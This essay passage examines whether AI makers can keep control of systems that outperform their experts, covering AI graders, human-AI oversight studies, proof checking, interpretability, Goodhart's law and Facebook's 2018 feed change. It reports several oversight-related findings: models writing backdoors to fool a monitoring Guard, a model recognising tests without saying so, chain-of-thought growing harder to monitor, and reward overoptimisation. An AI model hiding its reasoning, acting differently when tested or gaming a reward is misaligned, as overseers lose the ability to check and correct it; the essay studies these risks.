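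The differences between the games matter more than the exact figures. In the debates, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them, so a widening gap in ability harms oversight less there. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard, which makes the backdoor result less alarming than it looks. The games also involve an opponent that tries to win, whereas Korinek's argument requires only a system whose mistakes people cannot see.

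A maker short of capable experts might use AI graders instead. METR, which measures what AI models can do, tried this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*, a Russian account of the study, Antipov (2026) reports that the models' grades agreed fairly well with the researchers' when the work came from a weaker model, but were too high when it came from an equal or stronger one. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of the work of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 0.2 higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that used such a grader would overestimate how much its newest model had improved.

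### When overriding makes the results worse

Experts who can sometimes spot a system's mistakes may still be unable to improve on it by stepping in. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

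They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64. But they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The result depended heavily on which that was:

- Where people were better than the AI, combining them gained 0.46 over the people alone.
- Where the AI was better than people, combining them lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

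In one study, an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent when they saw the AI's prediction, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people lose the ability to judge when to correct a system at about the point where it becomes better than they are at the task.

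The same team did a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text and images. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, which AI agents had found, screened and read. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Almost none of the studies had appeared in the earlier analysis, so this is a replication on new data, although the team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which suggests that some of the loss comes from having people redo the whole decision.

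Neither analysis observed anyone giving up on overrides, so this is an inference, though an easy one to make. A manager who compares the hotel figures will notice that human review lowers accuracy by four points and will be tempted to remove it. If the manager does, the reviewers will lose practice and bringing them back will become harder.

The manager may also be wrong to remove the human reviewers. These experiments scored people and the AI on the same measure, such as accuracy, but a reviewer may be there to protect something else. If human reviewers of loan applications lower the accuracy of default predictions by a percentage point but catch a form of discrimination that nobody measures, the company's figures will show only the lost accuracy. Letting people override the system can also protect against its failures. A pilot who normally flies worse than the autopilot is still useful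 when the autopilot fails, as long as the pilot can recognise the failure.

### Speed and volume

Wiener noted that a machine need not be more intelligent than people to act faster than they can respond. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. The modern equivalent is a team of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 changes to its software each day, and each change takes 15 minutes to review carefully. Even if the agents were mediocre programmers, reviewing a day's changes would take 500 hours, or the full working day of more than 60 people.

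*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to supervise, especially when one person is responsible for many agents. The problem is worst for tasks that are easy to do and hard to verify. Agents used as monitors can fail in the same ways, and they may report a problem without preventing it. The paper makes a legal argument and does not measure how much agent activity goes unreviewed.

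Volume is the easiest of these problems to solve. A company can check a random sample of outputs if its reviewers can recognise a bad one. It can also slow the system down or require approval for the few actions that the company could not undo.

### Where AI outperforms experts

By late 2026, Korinek's first premise held for much technical work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Antipov, METR often could not find experts who beat the best models at programming and optimisation.

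It has become hard to measure how far a system outperforms people, because the comparison requires people who can do the same tasks, and they are becoming scarce. METR added 36 harder tasks to its collection, but for 31 of them it relied on specialists' estimates of how long a person would need, because some would take hundreds of hours or require very rare skills.

The models do much worse where the work calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Antipov adds that the models kept proposing tests with automatically checkable answers even when METR asked for something else. The best models judged critiques of philosophical arguments better than METR's estimate for experts with five minutes to think,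 but no public model matched experts with fifteen. These limits may not last, since Newsroom America reports that the newest models' test designs are borderline acceptable, while those of a year earlier were clearly not.

Ordinary work also goes worse than benchmarks suggest. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with extrapolations from benchmarks. For tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's figure. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and he still calls the systems impressive. But a company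 that concludes from a benchmark that its system is better than experts may stop checking work that its staff still do better.

This unevenness arises because reinforcement learning suits tasks that a computer can easily score millions of times, such as programming and calculation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify automatically. AI has therefore tended to overtake experts first on the tasks where its maker least needs them to check the output.

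### Checking can be easier than producing

Step 3 of Korinek's argument requires that a maker cannot judge outputs that are better than its experts could have produced. This is plainly false for some tasks. Finding the two large primes that multiply to give a 300-digit number can take an enormous amount of computing, but a phone can multiply two candidates and compare the product with the original number.

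The AI proofs of 2026 are the most impressive examples. In early November, on the third day of a run, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers that experts had long failed to solve. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had since gone through it and understood it.

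To use Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel then tests each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test is the same whether the author is a professor or an AI, and it works even if no one can follow the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does, and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and understanding it takes much less skill than finding the proof.

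Such a check can even show that the experts are wrong. Later that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), reports that OpenAI's paper formalises the exponent in Lean. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, so if OpenAI had judged its system by their intuition, it might have discarded a correct result.

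Lean can help a maker ensure that the AI's proofs are valid, but not that they properly credit earlier work. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that a quantum theory of the strong nuclear force's carriers is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., November 2026), also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on.

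Outside mathematics, checking work is often no easier than producing it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models judged repaired answers less accurately when they could not have made the repair themselves. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of designs for machine-learning experiments, with a flaw planted in one of each pair. The models missed many of the flaws and favoured specific, conventional designs even when the flaw lay in those features. According to the paper, real reviews are likely to be harder because a real proposal comes without a sound version for comparison. The paper also cites evidence that the ability to produce can exceed the ability to judge, or the reverse, so neither is a reliable measure of the other.

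### Which tasks have an independent check

A system that outperforms experts endangers its maker's control when the maker has no independent check, meaning a way to tell good output from bad without matching the system's skill. Wen and colleagues' experiment adds another condition. If training rewards the system for passing a check, the check remains trustworthy only to the extent that passing it is the goal. A valid Lean proof of the right statement is exactly what a mathematician wants, but people want a program to do more than pass two simple tests.

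| Task | Best available check | How soon it gives a result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Proof checker | Usually minutes or hours | A formal statement that means something else |
| Code | Tests and human review | Minutes to days | Faults that no test triggers |
| Forecasts | What actually happens | Days to decades | Skill at predicting rare events |
| Feed ranking | Users' clicks and survey answers | Seconds to weeks | Effects on users' lives and on society |
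| Advice | Expert opinion, later results | Hours to years | What other advice would have led to |

Code is nearly as easy to check as a proof when someone can say precisely what the program should do. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that, instead of judging every change, people approve the decisions and contracts that machines check the changes against, since these are shorter, more stable and far fewer. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it shifts the difficulty to getting the contracts right. If the contract for a payment system omits the rule that no customer may pay twice, a program can satisfy the contract and still charge people twice.

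A forecaster's skill is easy to check if there are enough forecasts. Of 100 independent events that a system rates 70 percent likely, 70 should happen, give or take about 5, and an observer can count them without knowing how the system works. The observer cannot check a single forecast of a war or a financial crisis this way. A company that acts on such a forecast may also prevent the event and never learn whether the forecast was right.

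Advice is even harder to check, because a client who follows it sees only one outcome and cannot compare it with the alternatives. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, relied on human experts and found AI judges biased. But the experts' time was expensive, and another panel would have given different numbers. A tool can capture some of the experts' judgement. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a checker built with experts' guidance agreed closely with them about which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI agents Codex and Claude, left to develop their own standards, scored 0.30 and 0.03. Such a tool lets experts' judgement be applied more widely, but it also repeats their mistakes, so it is of little help once a system's advice is better than theirs.

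Feed ranking combines an easy task, predicting clicks, with a very hard one, judging whether a post benefits the person who sees it. Facebook's system outperforms people at predicting clicks, and Facebook can check a prediction within seconds, against billions of real clicks, without an expert. But Facebook can't learn from the system's accuracy or the speed of the check whether seeing a post left someone better off.

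## When nobody can explain how the system reaches its output

The second premise of Korinek's argument, that advanced systems are opaque, needs to specify to whom they are opaque, because a company can fully understand a system that mystifies its users. In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its system secret from competitors and from people who would game it. People may lack the training to read code. Or the system may be so large, and its learned rules so unlike human reasoning, that even a trained person with full access cannot follow it.

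Secrecy and lack of training mostly keep outsiders from understanding a system. Facebook can read its own code and employs people who understand it. X removed some of the secrecy when it published its ranking formula, but knowing the weight on replies doesn't explain why the model gives a particular post a 3 percent chance of getting one. X's engineers don't know either, at least not without an investigation. Only the opacity that comes from scale can therefore support Korinek's argument.

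"Scale" is a slightly misleading label, since one of Burrell's examples was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The patterns it had learned did not correspond to the loops and straight strokes a person might expect it to look for. Even a small network can be hard to follow because nobody required it to divide up the task as a person would.

### One decision and all decisions

In his Brookings article, Korinek contrasts explaining one decision with foreseeing them all. Suppose a company wants to know why its feed showed a user a post about a protest. Engineers can rerun the model, removing one signal each time. If the post's score falls from 0.34 to 0.12 without the user's history of replying to its author, and hardly changes when they remove anything else, they have a fair explanation. But it may not apply to another user who also replies to that author often but tends to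 mute people after arguing with them. For this user, the same history might lower the score.

Nobody could check every case in advance. Fifty signals that can each be on or off have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, which would take 36 years to test at a million per second, and Meta's models use thousands of signals. People trust a pocket calculator with sums nobody has tried because its designers know the procedure it follows, and that procedure covers every sum. Korinek's contrast is really between an explanation of one case and a general explanation, like the calculator's, that extends to cases nobody has seen.

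However, a maker can control a system's output without foreseeing everything about it. The maker can often measure the features of the output that matter for its goal, even if it cannot explain them.

### An effect Twitter could measure but not explain

When Twitter began to rank its home timeline by machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of its users worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4 percent of users who had the ranked timeline.

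They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Let r be the share of users with the ranked timeline who saw at least one tweet from a given set, and c the share of users with the chronological timeline who did. The amplification of the set is

a = r/c − 1

If 6 percent of ranked users and 3 percent of chronological users see something from a party's politicians, that party's amplification is 100 percent.

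The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases by more than 200 percent. Huszár and colleagues compared the largest mainstream left and right parties in each country. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43 percent and the Conservatives' by 167 percent. In the United Kingdom, the increase was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. The right also had a statistically significant advantage in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, but not in Germany.

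The obvious explanations did not fit the results well. Governing parties had no consistent advantage over the opposition, and leaving out senior members of the British and Canadian governments made little difference. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, so it was not simply favouring extremes. The results for American news outlets depended partly on which of two organisations' political bias ratings were used.

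Huszár and colleagues found no significant association between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians. Their explanation is that politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 of 100 users with chronological feeds and 20 of 100 users with ranked feeds. In each party, both politicians reach the same 10 chronological-feed users. In the first party, they also reach the same 20 ranked-feed users, so the party's reach rises from 10 to 20. In the second, they reach separate groups of 20, so the party's reach rises from 10 to 40. Every politician's amplification is 100 percent, as is the first party's, but the second party's is 300 percent. A company that measured only individual accounts could conclude that it had no problem.

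Users given the chronological timeline in the experiment still saw what users with the ranked one shared, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the true one. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing.

Huszár and colleagues did not know what caused the political gap. They mention that parties use Twitter differently, which may explain it, but leave the cause to further study. The corresponding authors worked at Twitter, so neither secrecy nor a lack of training can explain why they did not know.

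Twitter could have removed the effect by giving everyone the chronological timeline, but users would have lost any benefits of ranking. It could also have tried smaller changes and measured each one on random groups of users. Neither approach required an explanation, though knowing the cause would have shortened the search. If politicians on the right wrote tweets that drew more replies, giving replies less weight might have helped. The ranked timeline also included tweets that a user's contacts had liked, while the chronological one did not. If those tweets were the cause, Twitter would have needed a different change.

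An experiment like this can also detect only the effects that researchers choose to measure. Twitter had kept its control group since June 2016, but researchers found the gap only when they sorted politicians' accounts by party. If the ranking had favoured posts that made people lonelier, researchers could not have used the control group to discover this until they thought to measure loneliness.

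### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens between a model's input and its output. A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The model's maker can record every activation but has difficulty working out what the activations represent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces its research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

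Nobody can yet explain how a whole model reaches its output, but researchers can now interpret a good deal of what happens inside one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in plain language, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

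This training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the numbers, and such descriptions are not necessarily true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code that reads like English but means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods. A maker would also need to check a surprising description with other methods before relying on it.

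Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may represent Texas before it produces "Austin". A later version from Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, discards noisy data and finds such intermediate concepts more reliably.

Researchers can occasionally explain a narrow behaviour well enough to reverse it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the level of guessing. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier parts of the text. Activity linked to harm and activity linked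 to refusal together shifted attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing one component linked to refusal raised accuracy to 93 percent.

The explanation correctly predicted the result of an intervention, which is strong evidence for it. It also gives the maker a new way to change the model's output. But it covers only how one fairly old model answers one type of question, and researchers would have to start again to explain another behaviour.

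Some researchers think that much broader explanations are within reach. For years, one obstacle was that single neurons, the units inside a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run out of neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay by Cammarata for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that these researchers misread the evidence. A preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

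*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to distinguish passages that activated each neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. This test was fairly easy because few random passages have anything to do with a given neuron's topic, which for one neuron in the study was Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. In the situations where the neuron was most active, the simulation repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing it.

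These results weaken the claim that neural networks are incomprehensible in principle. They do not yet let us explain a network the way we can explain a calculator, because a person can know what every neuron responds to without knowing what all of them will do together on a new input. The most understandable tool is also not always the most useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that only wants to block harmful text may still do best with a second system that it can't explain.

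Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". Its companion piece describes interpretability as excellent for qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders and a member of the team, told Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

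Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities, announcing in December 2026 that it now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

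Part of the urgency comes from the loss of an easier source of explanations. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and makers monitor this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Long chains of thought are also hard to interpret. Most interpretability methods examine the computation behind a single token, as Google DeepMind points out, whereas a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, each chosen with some randomness and affecting the next.

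So Korinek's second premise still holds in 2026, though less completely than in 2021. Makers can explain more individual decisions and some narrow behaviours, but they still have no general explanation of how any leading model works.

### Control without explanation

A maker can lose control of a system even when it understands how the system works. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have understood every line of the program and still gone bankrupt, because the owner didn't know how many bottles people would buy.

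Medicine suggests that an AI's maker can control its output even when nobody can explain how the system reaches it. The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, and why it works is still uncertain. Trials showed that the drugs worked, at what dose and with what side effects, and doctors could use that knowledge to control the treatment. London argues that people should likewise judge medical AI mainly by careful tests of its accuracy, partly because medical theories about causes are so often incomplete or wrong.

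Relying on a plausible explanation can even cause harm. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 a large trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. The doctors had relied on a mechanism that no trial had checked. Trial results would have served them better, even without an explanation of how the drugs worked.

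Tests cover only the situations tested, but people who can explain how something produces the effect they want may still not know its unwanted effects. Aspirin illustrates both limits. It had been on sale for about 80 years when studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Scientists had discovered several years earlier, in 1971, how aspirin relieves pain, but this did not alert them to the danger. Researchers found it by comparing sick and healthy children, and cases fell steeply once parents stopped giving children the drug.

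The reply is stronger for AI than for medicines. An aspirin tablet in 1980 contained the same molecule as one in 1900, but a maker may retrain its model every few months and has to test each version again. Publishers and users also adapt to a feed in ways that patients do not adapt to a pill. And a language model, unlike a pill, may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Heavy use also limits what testing can rule out. If a maker tests 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures daily. Bringing the limit down to one per day would take 3 billion clean tests, and the result would hold only if tomorrow's conversations resembled today's. With a general explanation of how the system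 reaches its output, a maker could rule out some failures that it had never tested for.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor suggest using safeguards from other branches of engineering that don't depend on explaining how the AI works. These include fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, circuit breakers, which halt it when it crosses a threshold, and the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what its task requires. For example, if a company's payment software caps an AI agent's refunds at $100 each and $5,000 a day, the agent can't exceed those limits, no matter what happens inside the model.

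A cap like this works well for many AI agents, and makers should not wait for interpretability before using one. But the cap protects only against a danger somebody anticipated, and it also blocks a customer's legitimate claim for $150. It helps much less when the harm lies in the content of the output. A company can stop a chatbot from moving money, but it can't prevent the chatbot from giving bad medical advice without also preventing it from giving good advice. Opacity is most dangerous in systems like this chatbot, where the possible situations are too varied to test and the maker can't cap the damage in advance.

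### The computability argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program could reliably decide whether an AI will cause harm, however much people learned about how it works. Their proof builds on a 1936 result by the mathematician Alan Turing.

Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the code of any program and use the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. It would then do the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". If the contrary program is given its own code, either answer from the checker is wrong, so the checker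 cannot exist.

The argument about harm then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm(R, x), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input x will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input y. Write a new program that first runs T on y in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops on y, and otherwise it does not.
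4. So the verdict of Harm on the new program would reveal whether T stops on y, for any T and any y.
5. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. So Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that this applies to a superintelligent AI because it could run any program, including the one in step 2.

The proof shows that no checker can be right about every possible program, not that any particular program is impossible to check. It is easy to see, for example, that a program that only prints one word will stop. Engineers routinely prove that aircraft control software finishes each calculation in time, which they can do because they write the software to make the proof possible. Turing's result also leaves room for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A maker could refuse to run any program that such a checker had not cleared, though this would mean rejecting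 some harmless programs.

The theorem does not rule out checking a language model whose input and output are limited in length. The model always stops, and the number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle someone could check them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is Korinek's problem of foreseeing all decisions, and it does not depend on Turing's proof. An agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the case in the proof, though its maker can still set a time limit that stops it whether or not it has finished.

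The proof also assumes that the checker must decide before the program runs. A monitor could instead let the program in step 2 run indefinitely and block the harmful action if the program attempted it, without first determining whether T would stop. The monitor would only have to recognise the action as harmful. That is easy in the proof, where the harmful step is a separate instruction, but much harder when the output is a piece of advice or the order of posts in a feed.

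## When the measured target departs from the goal: Facebook's 2018 feed change

The contrast between AlphaGo and Facebook's feed suggests that performance and opacity are not enough for Korinek's argument, and that the system must also pursue a proxy that can diverge from its maker's goal. Discussing a study of X's feed, the researcher Ziv Epstein told Stanford (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure, and that they treat it as if it showed what people value.

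A proxy like this can work well until someone tries to raise it. When people write posts without thinking about the ranking, the posts with many comments may well be the more interesting ones. Once a post's audience depends on its comments, people write posts to attract comments. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

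### Why harder optimisation widens the gap

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality, and the other point is error. An answer that scores 6 points above average is expected to be 3 points above average in quality. Selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but the expected gap between score and quality grows from 1 point to 3.

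Quality falls only if something else also goes wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the cases a scoring model learned from, the model will also give high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants. A score also becomes unreliable when somebody deliberately manipulates it. The language models in the experiment were too weak to do that, but many publishers on a social network can.

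Human judgements would have cost too much for this experiment, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model, a network that scores answers, stand in for people. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, which served as the proxies. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers picked the answer with the highest proxy score and looked up its "true" score from the large model. As n grew, the true score followed this curve:

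true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and for the best of n answers it depends only on n:

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The constant α sets how steeply the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. The true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than they would be without selection. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a maker who watches only that score will not notice the peak.

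These constants are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, while Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of the longer runs. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so makers can reduce the problem by improving the proxy. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the language model that wrote the answers. The larger one wrote better answers from the start, but the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same as the smaller one's. Two sizes are not much evidence, but they suggest that the danger depends more on how hard a maker optimizes for a flawed score than on how capable the system is.

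Later researchers found the same pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, and correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a maker can safely go with a given amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a maker with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion to double it. The predicted shape fitted well in their experiments, which ran from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and again used a large model in place of people.

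A maker can also collect fresh judgements and retrain the proxy during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the optimisation into k such rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. A second round adds 0.69βd, but an eleventh adds only about 0.10βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as a way to slow the decline, with diminishing returns.

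### What Facebook changed

Nobody has published such a curve for Facebook's feed, but the leaked documents record what happened when the company adopted a new proxy. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*, Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that the product teams would shift their focus from relevant content to helping people "have more meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as "connecting with people" instead of "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with others, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

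The company had a second, less publicised motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, part of the Wall Street Journal's 2021 series, Hagey and Horwitz reported that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017 and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that the teams investigating the decline had "never really figured out why metrics declined".

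Facebook's proxy for meaningful social interactions was a points system known as MSI. According to Metz's October 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used earlier experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if their posts got more likes or comments. So the points partly reflected what people found meaningful and partly what would lead them to post more.

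The formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, so a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word message of sympathy. The formula then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

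Compare a baby photo that gets 1,000 likes and 10 significant comments with a political attack that gets 100 likes, 100 angry reactions and 50 significant comments:

- Baby photo: 1,000 × 1 + 10 × 30 = 1,300 points
- Political attack: 100 × 1 + 100 × 5 + 50 × 30 = 2,100 points

The attack post ranks higher with a quarter as many interactions. The real feed applied the weights to each user's predicted reactions instead of counting past ones, but the weights favoured the same kind of post.

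The relationship multiplier could have put the baby photo ahead of the attack. If only friends reacted to the photo and only strangers reacted to the attack, the photo's reactions would count at full value and the attack would drop to 630 points. But when strangers react to two public posts, the multiplier shrinks both scores by the same factor, so the attack stays ahead. This may be why the change worked better among friends than for news and politics.

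### What Facebook's staff found

The change achieved part of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, but according to an internal note from 2019 cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at their feeds.

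In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did not spread well. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had a commercial reason to complain, but Facebook's own research supported Peretti. In November, a researcher found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers.

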